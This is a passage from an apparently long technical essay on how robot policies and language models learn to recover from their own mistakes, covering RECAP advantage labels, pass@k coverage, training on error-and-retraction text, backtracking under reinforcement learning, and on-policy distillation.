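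A direct test of whether pretraining on mistakes and recoveries helps a model recover would pretrain two models on equal amounts of data, one with the mistakes and recoveries removed. Both would then be fine-tuned on the same curated demonstrations and started from the same off-course states. Rough data may contain few recoveries. Hu and colleagues found that they were rare in DROID, one of the public datasets in π0's pretraining mixture.

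Later figures from Physical Intelligence come slightly closer to measuring recovery. Adding recordings from Weave, a partner company, to the pretraining of a newer model, π0.6, reduced missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50% per load of laundry. The count of missed grasps includes only cases with at least two misses in a row, so it partly reflects whether the robot corrects itself after the first. But this comparison tests the effect of adding data, so it doesn't show whether rough data improves recovery more than clean data does.

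### RECAP step by step

Fine-tuning on curated demonstrations can't show a robot how to fix the mistakes that it makes afterwards. The robot's own attempts contain those mistakes, but copying the attempts would teach it to repeat them. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, introduced a method called RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies, where RL stands for reinforcement learning). It works as follows:

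1. Run the policy on the task. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct a mistake.
2. Train a second network, the value function, to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. Failed attempts count as a very large number of steps.
3. Estimate the advantage of each action by comparing the prediction at that moment with the prediction 50 steps, or one second, later.
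4. Label the action "Advantage: positive" if the estimate is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Human corrections always get the positive label.
5. Train the policy by cloning on all the data, with the label as an additional input.
6. When the robot works, give the policy the positive label at every step.

Engineers can repeat the cycle. Each round starts again from the pretrained model, which Amin and colleagues found helped avoid drift over several rounds. They also used the labels in pretraining, where only about 30% of the demonstration data counted as positive.

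If the value function predicts m steps remaining before an action and m′ steps remaining 50 steps later, the advantage is

A = m − m′ − 50

An action is therefore good if it brings success closer by more than the time it took. The company's announcement, Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter, the handle that holds the coffee, at a bad angle and then can't insert it. The failure appears during insertion, but the mistake was the grasp. With invented numbers, the estimates might be:

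| What the robot does | Steps remaining before | Steps remaining after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps the handle at a bad angle | 400 | 500 | −150 |
| Pushes it against the machine without success | 500 | 500 | −50 |
| Puts it down to grasp it again | 500 | 420 | +30 |

With a threshold of zero, only the last action gets a positive label. The policy can learn this recovery from a slow or failed attempt without learning the bad grasp, whereas a filter that ranks whole attempts would probably discard all three actions. But the value function can identify the bad angle only if it was trained on the outcomes of attempts with such grasps. RECAP therefore uses mistakes as evidence about which actions lead to failure.

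### How the label changes the policy

In the earlier example of ten visits to the edge of a road, the driver steered back in four and went straight in six, so a cloned policy steers back 40% of the time. Suppose steering back gets a positive label 90% of the time and going straight gets one 20% of the time. On average, 3.6 recoveries and 1.2 mistakes then get positive labels. A policy that receives the positive label steers back in 3.6 out of 4.8 cases, or 75% of the time.

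Amin and colleagues can strengthen this effect without further training. They omit the label from 30% of the training examples, so the policy also learns how likely each action is without it. Write p(a) for that probability and p(a | positive) for the probability with the positive label. The robot then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

p(a) × (p(a | positive) / p(a))^β

With β = 1, this is the policy with the positive label. With β = 2, the policy in the example steers back 93% of the time. Amin and colleagues keep β between 1.5 and 2.5 when they use this option, because high values can make the robot move too aggressively. They mostly control the policy through the threshold, which they usually set so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts counts as positive.

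The label can't add a good action that the data lacks. If the driver had gone straight all ten times at the edge, asking for a good action there would not produce a turn back. Human corrections can supply one, but Amin and colleagues write that taking over disrupts the run and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. They use corrections mainly for large mistakes and the robot's own attempts for speed and finer details. Labeling every correction as positive is still risky, given how poorly HG-DAgger worked with novices in the almond-scooping study.

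### Espresso, laundry and cardboard boxes

Physical Intelligence tested the resulting model, π∗0.6, on its own robots, and human raters judged the attempts. The tasks and their time limits were making a double espresso (200 seconds), folding T-shirts and shorts (200 seconds), folding more varied laundry (500 seconds), and assembling, labeling and stacking a cardboard box (600 seconds). For the varied laundry, the team trained on 11 kinds of item but measured performance on button-up shirts, one of the hardest.

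Amin and colleagues compared the final model with a version that had the same kind of pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations, but no data from the robot's own attempts or from corrections. Adding that data more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour for espresso and varied laundry. The failure rate fell by about half. The final model's success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. The added espresso data consisted of 414 autonomous attempts and 429 attempts with corrections.

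In its announcement, the company claims that the success rate for espresso also more than doubled. Since the final rate was above 90%, the initial rate would have to have been below 50%, and failures would have fallen by a factor of more than five. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's "about a factor of two" reduction in failures. Amin and colleagues later presented the work at Robotics: Science and Systems 2026, a research conference, but the company made the measurements itself.

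On the T-shirt and shorts task, two rounds of 300 attempts each, without human corrections, raised throughput by about 50%. RECAP also did much better on this task than AWR (advantage-weighted regression), which trains on the same data but gives poor actions little weight. AWR's policy succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly. The comparison favors labeling poor data and training on it over largely ignoring it. However, AWR started from a model pretrained without advantage labels, which may explain part of the difference.

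In one experiment targeting a single mistake, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of RECAP, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text of the paper attributes this to reinforcement learning without human interventions. However, the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear whether the robot's own attempts were enough.

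None of these tests separates better recovery from fewer mistakes. Both would raise throughput and success, and RECAP gives the policy examples of both.

### Quality labels instead of curated fine-tuning

The company's next model drops the curated last stage. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained one model on demonstrations, failures, human interventions and attempts by earlier models, and used it on difficult tasks without fine-tuning it for each one. The training data comes with three kinds of label:

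- the length of the recording, rounded to the nearest 500 steps;
- its overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 5;
- whether the robot makes a mistake in the current segment.

People score the recordings for quality and mark the mistakes. When the robot runs, the engineers request a quality score of 5, no mistakes, and a length that only the fastest 15% of recordings achieve.

Labeling mistakes is similar to leaving them out of the loss, except that the policy still trains on them, as examples of what to do when the input specifies a mistake. Both methods require someone to find where the mistake begins, and Ai and colleagues describe their annotations as coarse.

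In the reported results, the single model roughly matched the specialized versions of π∗0.6 on espresso, laundry and boxes, and had higher throughput on varied laundry and box building. Training on the same data without the quality labels lowered performance on all the tasks, especially throughput, which is good evidence that the policy needs the labels to make use of mixed data. Leaving out the attempts by earlier models also lowered performance, but those attempts include skillful runs by π∗0.6, so this doesn't show that the poor attempts helped.

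Ai and colleagues believe that poor data makes the model more robust by showing it more varied states, which is close to the original argument for π0. They still use data quality to guide the policy, but they give it to the policy as an input instead of using it to order the training. In principle, this avoids the risk that a final stage of clean data will weaken the recoveries learned earlier.

### When more pretraining makes a policy narrower

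Long training can cause a similar loss within a single stage. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, studied this in simulation. They trained separate policies on five tasks with 200 demonstrations each, and also trained π0.5, another Physical Intelligence model, on 65 tasks with 100 demonstrations each. At different points in training, they ran the policy several times from the same starting position. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds:

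pass@k = average over starting positions of 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

where q is the chance of success in one run from that position. With k = 1, this is the ordinary success rate. A large k measures coverage, meaning how many starting positions the policy can solve at all.

Suppose half of the starting positions are easy and half are hard:

| Stage of training | q, easy starts | q, hard starts | pass@1 | pass@8 |
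|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 80% | 20% | 50% | 92% |
| Later | 99% | 5% | 52% | 67% |

The later policy has slightly higher average success, but it has nearly lost the ability to solve the hard cases. The numbers here are invented, but Sun and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments, where pass@k for large k peaked early and then declined while average success was still improving.

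One study attributes the loss of recovery behavior to overfitting. The researchers trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations of the same task. The policies' predictions for new observations first grew more alike, then diverged as each policy fitted its own examples more closely. Error on held-out data rose most for observations with few similar training examples. Clean demonstrations usually contain few examples similar to off-course states, so prolonged training on them may be especially harmful in those states.

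Coverage also affected later training. Fine-tuning on target tasks worked better from the earlier version of π0.5 than from the version at the end of pretraining, even though the two had similar average success. The earlier versions of the separate policies also produced runs that were more useful as training data. Sun and colleagues added each version's successful runs to the original demonstrations and trained a new policy on the combined data. On a threading task, the new policy succeeded 37.1% of the time with runs from the earlier version and 32.1% with runs from the final one.

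Average held-out error tended to favor the later versions. Sun and colleagues instead sample many actions for each held-out observation and examine the full range of errors, including the lowest. This lets them decide when to stop training without running the robot. But their coverage measure starts each attempt afresh, so it doesn't test whether the policy can recover from a mistake. A robot that misses the collar can benefit from that coverage only if it can first pull the hanger back out.

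*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) addresses a related weakness of plain cloning, which can assign almost no probability to actions the demonstrator sometimes takes. If a demonstrator steers left in 10% of visits to some state, five recorded visits have a 59% chance of containing no left turn. A policy that copies those five exactly will never turn left, so reinforcement learning can't learn from its runs that turning left works.

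The proposed remedy is to train the policy on what the demonstrator might plausibly do, given how much data there is. In the simplest version, which treats every probability of turning left as equally likely beforehand, five right turns in a row still leave a 1 in 7 chance that the next turn is left. After 500 right turns, the chance is 1 in 502. The policy therefore varies its actions less and copies the demonstrator more closely as the number of examples grows. The paper proves that the method does no worse than plain cloning before fine-tuning, and reports that reinforcement learning then improves it more than a cloned policy, in simulation and on real robots. In an off-course state with few examples, the extra variety could include a recovery action, but the policy would still have to learn through reinforcement learning that the action works.

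## Language models trained on solutions with the mistakes left in

Robot recordings include the operators' mistakes, so developers can label them or filter them out. Published text mostly lacks mistakes, because writers delete the ones they notice before publishing. Language models learn from such text by behavior cloning. The observation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the expert is whoever wrote the text. But when a model answers a question, it continues text that it wrote itself, including any errors.

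A language model can't erase a wrong line, so it can recover only by writing something after it, such as a retraction and a corrected line. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that people are unlikely to publish a wrong sentence followed immediately by its correction, so ordinary training text may contain almost no examples of such recovery.

### LeCun's argument and the errors it treats as final

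In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that this way of generating text is doomed. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, the chance that an answer is correct is 50% at 693 tokens and less than 1% at 5,000. Better training lowers e, but as long as e is above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong.

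The same formula applies to the car that leaves its lane and never comes back. LeCun's slides, as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, include the condition "assuming independence of errors". LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

The usual reply concerns a different assumption, that no error can be repaired. *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a LessWrong forum discussion, includes the objection that a model reasoning in writing can make a wrong estimate, then revise it and get the right answer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether errors in real systems are independent and unrecoverable, especially when a separate program checks the output.

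As with the car, even slow repair changes the result. If the model goes off course with probability 0.001 per token and gets back on course with probability 0.01 per token, it has about a 91% chance of being on course after 5,000 tokens and the same chance after 50,000. Whether LeCun's conclusion holds therefore depends on how often models repair their errors, which the formula leaves out.

The same formula can also support a more optimistic view. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate how long a task can be before a model's chance of success falls below one half. The limit is 69 steps if the model gets each step right 99% of the time, and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. The paper adopts LeCun's assumptions only for this calculation, and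 its experiments show that real models violate one of them.

### Models that err more after their own errors

Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives one word and must look up the word's number and add it to a running total.

They scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Suppose the true total is 40 but the model has written 45, and the next number is 12. An answer of 57 counts as correct, so the old mistake isn't counted again at every later turn.

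Almost all the models were nearly perfect at the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

To test whether this happened simply because the text was getting longer, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were still nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it.

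They suggest that it follows from training models to predict the most likely continuation. A list with several wrong sums probably comes from a careless source, so another wrong sum is a reasonable prediction. If so, besides having too few examples for off-course states, the model may have learned from human text that errors tend to follow errors, much as the policy approaching the yellow light learned that braking follows braking.

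A model's chance of a flawless answer depends only on how often it errs when every earlier step is correct. After an error, self-conditioning makes the model less likely to get the next step right.

Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought before answering, behaved differently. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models had about the same accuracy at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

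Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may shift a model from continuing whatever text it is given toward getting the task right. Or the model may escape the effect because its earlier reasoning is no longer in the text and it works out each turn from scratch. The reasoning they inspected did not refer back to earlier answers, which favors the second explanation. So these models may have been ignoring their errors rather than repairing them. Ordinary models also did better when Sinha and colleagues deleted all but the most recent turns, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on the older turns.

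Asking models to check their previous answer at every turn worked less well. It helped Google's Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used up the available space for text, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

Similar failures occur outside the artificial adding task. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs on three tests of AI agents. They judged that a pattern like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on the online-shopping test WebShop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. These are rough estimates, since whether a single step was a mistake is often a matter of opinion.

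### Searches with the dead ends included

Reasoning models can recover from their own errors, but their training combines many ingredients. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a simpler experiment in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, with small models trained from scratch on the game Countdown. The player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target.

Their programs produced two kinds of training text for 500,000 problems with four numbers each. The first kind contains only the steps of a correct solution. For making 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, it reads, in shortened form:

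1. 74 + 24 = 98, which leaves 36, 44 and 98.
2. 36 + 44 = 80, which leaves 98 and 80.
3. 98 − 80 = 18, the target.

The other kind records an entire search, including the options that the program tried and left. For the same problem, one such search goes roughly like this:

1. Try 74 − 44 = 30, which leaves 24, 36 and 30.
2. Try 44 − 36 = 8 instead, then three other first steps.
3. Return to 24, 36 and 30. Try 36 − 24 = 12, which leaves 30 and 12, then four other second steps.
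4. Return to each of the other first steps and try five second steps from each.
5. Return to 30 and 12. Try 30 − 12 = 18, the target.

This search contains 31 calculations instead of three. The programs used 12 search strategies, none of them very good, and only 57% of the recorded searches found a solution. The model trained on searches was therefore trained on about 285,000 correct solutions, compared with 500,000 for the other model.

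The model trained on solutions with the mistakes left in nevertheless solved 51.27% of new problems, while the model trained only on correct solutions solved 25.73%. The results were similar for targets that had not appeared in training.

Gandhi and colleagues kept the unsuccessful attempts in the training loss, so the model learned both to produce them and to back out of them. This does little harm in Countdown, because the model can return to any earlier position by writing it out again. A wrong step only uses up some of the 4,096 tokens available.

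However, the result doesn't isolate the ability to recover. A model that writes only the solution has to get the first step right immediately, which is hard, while a model that searches can try dozens of combinations. The searching model also gets far more practice at arithmetic, because both models trained for the same number of steps and each search contains many more sums than a solution. A closer comparison would let the solution-only model make several attempts with the same total length as a search. The experiment also doesn't show whether the failed searches helped or whether the successful ones would have been enough.

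Further training on outcomes improved the searching model by 5 to 6 percentage points. Gandhi and colleagues tried two methods: repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, and reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on correctness and length. The improved models made fewer arithmetic errors and found solutions in fewer steps. They solved about 36% of a sample of training problems on which the original program's search had failed and about 4% of problems that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

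*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) replaces one position in the model's own search with a position on the path to a known solution, deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue from there. This resembles a human briefly taking over from a robot and then returning control.

### Deliberate errors and immediate retractions

In Countdown, a step that doesn't lead to a solution is often reasonable to try. Ye and colleagues studied steps that are wrong. They used a program to generate school-style word problems in which some quantities depend on others. To make the arithmetic trivial, numbers wrap around at 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7.

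The typical mistake on these problems is to start on a quantity before computing the others it depends on. Ye and colleagues inserted such mistakes into correct solutions. At the start of each step, with a fixed probability, the program names a quantity that can't be computed yet and follows it with a marker that means "go back". It may do this several times in a row. Part of one solution, put into plainer words, is:

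1. School daypacks in a dance studio: 17.
2. School daypacks in a film studio: go back.
3. Messenger backpacks in a film studio: 13.
4. Central High's backpacks: go back.
5. Central High's film studios: 17 + 13 = 7.
6. School daypacks in a film studio: 12 + 13 + 7 = 9.

Line 2 is a mistake because that quantity depends on the results of lines 3 and 5. By line 6, it can be computed.

Ye and colleagues trained a separate model from scratch for each error rate, using the same total number of tokens each time. Errors make solutions longer, so models with higher error rates trained on fewer problems. In some versions, the researchers also masked the errors by leaving the wrong quantity names out of the training loss. Those names remained in the model's input, and the model still learned to write the marker after them.

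The table gives accuracy in percent. The hard problems need 23 operations and have the question before the description. The models tested on them had trained on problems that need at most 15 operations.

| Error rate | Hard problems, errors in the loss | Hard problems, errors masked | All tests, errors in the loss | All tests, errors masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.3 | – | 91.8 | – |
| 0.05 | 78.8 | 82.3 | 93.3 | 93.1 |
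| 0.1 | 81.7 | 84.0 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| 0.2 | 88.3 | 90.9 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| 0.4 | 90.2 | – | 96.4 | – |
| 0.5 | 94.5 | 93.2 | 97.5 | 97.7 |

Accuracy on the hard problems rose from 78.3% without errors to 94.5% when the program inserted an error at half of the steps. Masking made almost no difference to the averages, although the masked models learned only to respond to mistakes and never to produce them. This is unusually direct evidence on whether a learner needs the expert's mistakes. The models needed text containing an error followed by the right response, but they did not need to learn to make the error.

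The unmasked errors did no harm because the models hardly ever made them, even though cloning should copy errors too. With an error rate of 0.2, the models used the marker fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Even at 0.5, they used it only two to four times on average, and masking lowered that number.

This is because the errors were random. Suppose a step has two correct options and eight wrong ones, and half of the training examples contain an error there. Each correct option appears in about 25% of examples, and each wrong one in about 6%. A model that writes the most probable option will choose a correct one, whereas a model that reproduced the frequencies would be wrong half the time. As with human slips in robot demonstrations, the model would lose this protection if the expert usually made the same mistake.

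### Noticing an error without being able to fix it

The models trained only on flawless solutions had some ability to detect their mistakes. Ye and colleagues trained a small detector on such a model's internal activity to predict whether the quantity the model had just named could be computed. The detector was right about 99% of the time overall, but it caught about 60% of the model's mistakes.

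Whenever this detector found an error, the software deleted the unfinished step and had the model generate another. On problems with 23 operations and the description first, this raised accuracy only from 78% to about 80%, compared with up to 95% for models trained on errors and retractions. A perfect detector would have raised accuracy much more.

Generating the step again also relies on chance to produce a better one. An earlier paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series (2024) found that many mistakes on these problems are systematic, not just bad luck in choosing words, and that some could be detected in the model's internal activity before it had written anything. A model may well repeat a systematic error, like a robot that keeps closing its gripper in the same wrong place.

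Ye and colleagues then tried to add the missing skill to a model trained on flawless solutions by fine-tuning it on solutions with an error rate of 0.2. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a relatively small number of new ones. Average accuracy was between 85.2% and 92.9%, depending on the number of new parameters and on masking. The original model had scored 91.8%, and a model trained on the same kind of data from the start scored 96.2%. Masking mattered more here. With the fewest new parameters, accuracy was 90.5% with masking and 85.2% without.

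Fine-tuning all the parameters did work, averaging 96.9%. But it took as much data as the original training, and training on solutions with errors from the beginning worked about as well for the same total amount of training. So the problem was more that LoRA could change too little than that the examples came late. Ye and colleagues conjecture that a model has to revise its internal calculations to find an alternative after a mistake, which requires larger changes than detecting the mistake does. They recommend including corrections in pretraining.

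Real text has no accompanying program that can insert carefully constructed errors, so they also tested a crude substitute. The software takes a later step from the same correct solution, inserts its quantity too early, and adds the marker. Like the shifted camera images for ALVINN, these examples can be computed from clean demonstrations without understanding the task. At a rate of 0.1, average accuracy was 95.5%, slightly better than the 94.9% for carefully constructed errors. At 0.5 it fell to 74.6%, far below the model trained on flawless solutions. Some of the inserted steps are not mistakes, because the quantity could already be computed, so at high rates the model may learn to retract correct steps.

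These experiments cover one type of mistake in artificial problems, and the retraction always comes before any later step has built on the error. The training data therefore doesn't show how to work out which later steps still hold, as a person has to do after finding a wrong assumption early in a proof.

### Wrong answers that teach a model to backtrack

Some of the Stream of Search researchers returned to Countdown with general-purpose language models in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025). They used the same reinforcement learning method to train two models with about three billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, with a small bonus for the right format. Both models started with similarly low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

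The researchers looked for behaviors that might explain the difference. Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, also rarely backtracked.

Gandhi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 solutions before reinforcement learning, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write solutions that displayed particular habits. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen if it had been trained on examples of backtracking, but stayed at roughly 30 to 35% if it had been trained on empty reasoning or on meaningless filler of the same length. So the gain came from the content of the examples and not simply from having more room to write.

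One set of examples contained only solutions with wrong final answers, although they still showed checking and backtracking. Llama did as well after training on this set as on the one that included correct answers.

The model learned from the wrong solutions how to give up on an approach and start another. Reinforcement learning later trained it for correctness by rewarding the attempts in which this led to the right answer. A model that only cloned the wrong solutions would not have had this correction. Noisy robot scripts helped offline reinforcement learning in the same way.

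Two differences may explain why fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples helped here, when Ye and colleagues had failed to teach correction by fine-tuning. They expected fine-tuning to produce a finished skill, while here it only had to make backtracking common enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Llama had also trained on a large and varied body of text, which probably included at least some corrections.

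Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from each of two mathematical collections and found that checking and backtracking were infrequent. They selected documents that showed the four habits they were studying and rewrote them as questions with worked reasoning, totaling 8.3 million tokens. Llama matched Qwen after further pretraining on this text followed by reinforcement learning. A control set of the same size with few signs of these habits led to only limited improvement.

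### Does reinforcement learning create backtracking?

Reinforcement learning on outcomes trains a model on its own text, so nobody has to demonstrate a recovery. But the model must sometimes recover from a mistake on its own before training can reward it for doing so.

A small calculation shows the difference between amplifying a habit and creating one. Suppose a model backtracks in 1% of its answers, and is right 60% of the time when it backtracks and 30% when it doesn't. Each time developers retrain the model on only its correct answers, the odds of backtracking double. After seven rounds, it backtracks in about 56% of its answers. A model that never backtracked at the start still doesn't after seven rounds.

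The habit only has to appear at some point in training. With Gandhi and colleagues' settings, a model produced about 256,000 answers. A habit that appears in one answer in 1,000 would occur about 256 times, but one that appears in one in a million would probably not occur at all.

Their results fit the view that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies habits a model already has. Backtracking and checking became more frequent in the models that already did them, while Llama hardly acquired them without the examples. The training also weakened habits that didn't help. When the examples included all four habits, the model kept backtracking and checking but gradually stopped setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Late in training, Qwen stopped explicitly commenting on most wrong results and tried one combination after another until it found the right one.

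This evidence comes from one number game, two small models and 250 training steps, so it doesn't rule out that longer training on harder problems could produce backtracking in a model that almost never does it. Gandhi and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, as a case in which search-like behavior emerged through reinforcement learning. But behavior that seems new may have already been present at a very low rate. To check, researchers would have to count backtracking in many of the model's answers from before reinforcement learning, or remove backtracking from the pretraining text and see whether it still appears.

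"Backtracking" also covers more than repairing an error. A model may have learned to write that an approach won't work without being able to tell whether that's true. Sinha and colleagues' models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by wrong entries in their history, apparently because they didn't consult those entries. Neither result shows how well a model would do at finding an error in its own earlier work and keeping the parts that are still sound. A teacher who comments on the model's own text can identify the step that went wrong, but a reward for the final answer doesn't, so it guides the model only indirectly.

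## Language models corrected on their own output

Distillation means training one language model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. In ordinary distillation, the teacher writes the text and the student learns to continue it, which is behavior cloning. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, the teacher computes the probability it would have given each of the student's tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

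*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduced generalized knowledge distillation (GKD) and compared it to DAgger, with the student as the learner and the teacher as the expert. At each training step, GKD uses text generated by the student with probability λ and text from a fixed dataset otherwise. An earlier method, ImitKD, had mixed the two sources, but Agarwal and colleagues also tried λ = 1, where the student generates all the text. The teacher's feedback is of little use until the student can generate passable text, so they started from students already trained on a fixed dataset.

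### A score for every token

For a given prefix (the text so far), let s(v) be the student's probability that the next token is v, and t(v) the teacher's. The reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(s‖t) = ∑ᵥ s(v) × log(s(v) / t(v))

The reverse KL divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and large when the student gives high probability to tokens that are very unlikely under the teacher. The loss averages this divergence over the prefixes the student has written. Summing over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so many developers use only the token the student sampled and penalize it by log s − log t, where s and t are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give that token. The average of this penalty over the student's next-token distribution equals the reverse KL divergence.

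Suppose the question is 4 + 2 × 5, and the student writes "6 × 5 = 30" in three tokens. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the penalties are:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 3.00 |
| × 5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| = 30 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Nearly all the penalty falls on "6", where the student added before multiplying. The wrong answer, 30, gets a small reward because it is the right result for 6 × 5. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) contains a real example. The answer to a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan is zero because they melt. The student treated the puzzle as arithmetic, and the penalties fell on the tokens that began its wrong lines of reasoning but not on its final answer.

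Each penalty concerns only one token. Developers could also penalize "6" for the errors it causes later, much as AggreVaTe trains on the total cost that follows an action. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the worst-case bound on the variance of the training update then grows with T⁴ instead of T², where T is the number of tokens. Most developers therefore keep the single-token penalty.

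The penalty on "6" teaches the student to avoid the mistake, but learning to recover from it is harder under this loss. Suppose that after "= 30" the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.0001. The student almost never writes "Wait", so it almost never receives the reward for doing so. Computing the full sum still gives only a weak training push towards "Wait", because reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability. If all other tokens count as one, this push (the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score) is about 0.0009. Forward KL, which swaps the two models in the formula, gives a push of about 0.4, some 450 times stronger.

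Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *O²PD* that, under a common form of reverse KL, the push toward tokens the teacher prefers disappears when the student gives those tokens no probability. Forward KL is closer to DAgger, which trains on the expert's choice however unlikely the learner was to make it. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best loss depended on the task. According to Thinking Machines Lab, training on teacher-written text can add tokens the student would never have used, and reverse KL then selects among the student's existing behaviors. This is a good reason to begin with teacher-written text, as with the 1,000 backtracking examples that prepared Llama for reinforcement learning.

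### Better scores for less computing

Agarwal and colleagues tested GKD on T5 models, with students of 77 to 800 million parameters and a teacher of about 3 billion. Averaged over student sizes, GKD improved on the starting student by 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic word problems. On summarization, a student trained on its own output for 5% of the articles, without human-written summaries, did better than one trained by supervised distillation on all the articles with their summaries.

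In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe how Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models, first on teacher-written text and then by on-policy distillation. They also compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model. AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. Scores are in percent.

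| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written text only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computing time, although someone first has to build the stronger teacher. Yang and colleagues also report that distillation raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning did not. They take this as a sign that the student could explore more widely, but the gain was only one problem in each year's competition.

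This comparison doesn't show whether more teacher-written text would have worked as well. Thinking Machines Lab addressed this question with a similar student, which reached 60% on AIME 2024 after training on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts. By extending the trend from the first phase, the company estimated that reaching 70% with teacher-written text alone would take about 2 million prompts. If that estimate is right, on-policy distillation needed one-ninth of the computing when the teacher's answers already existed, and about one-thirtieth when the teacher still had to write them. Nobody ran the larger training to check the estimate.

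Other developers have adopted the method. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the MiMo and GLM-5 models alongside Qwen3.

### An expert that finishes the run

An agent that repairs software can take 80 turns to read files, run tests and edit code. Its history includes its own earlier text and the files it changed, and both can drift from what the expert would have produced. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this drift in student models cloned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used an embedding model to turn each run's history into a list of numbers at every turn, then measured the distance between the students' histories and the expert's. The distance dipped slightly until around turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that.

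Their remedy resembles a human takeover on a robot, except that software chooses the moment at random:

1. The student starts work on a bug.
2. At a turn drawn evenly from 0 to 30, the expert model takes over and finishes the run. Nobody tells it that another model wrote the earlier turns.
3. Unit tests check the repair, and the researchers discard runs that fail.
4. A simple filter removes runs with long repetitions, such as the same action three times in a row.
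5. The student trains on the expert's turns only. Its own turns remain in the input but not in the loss.

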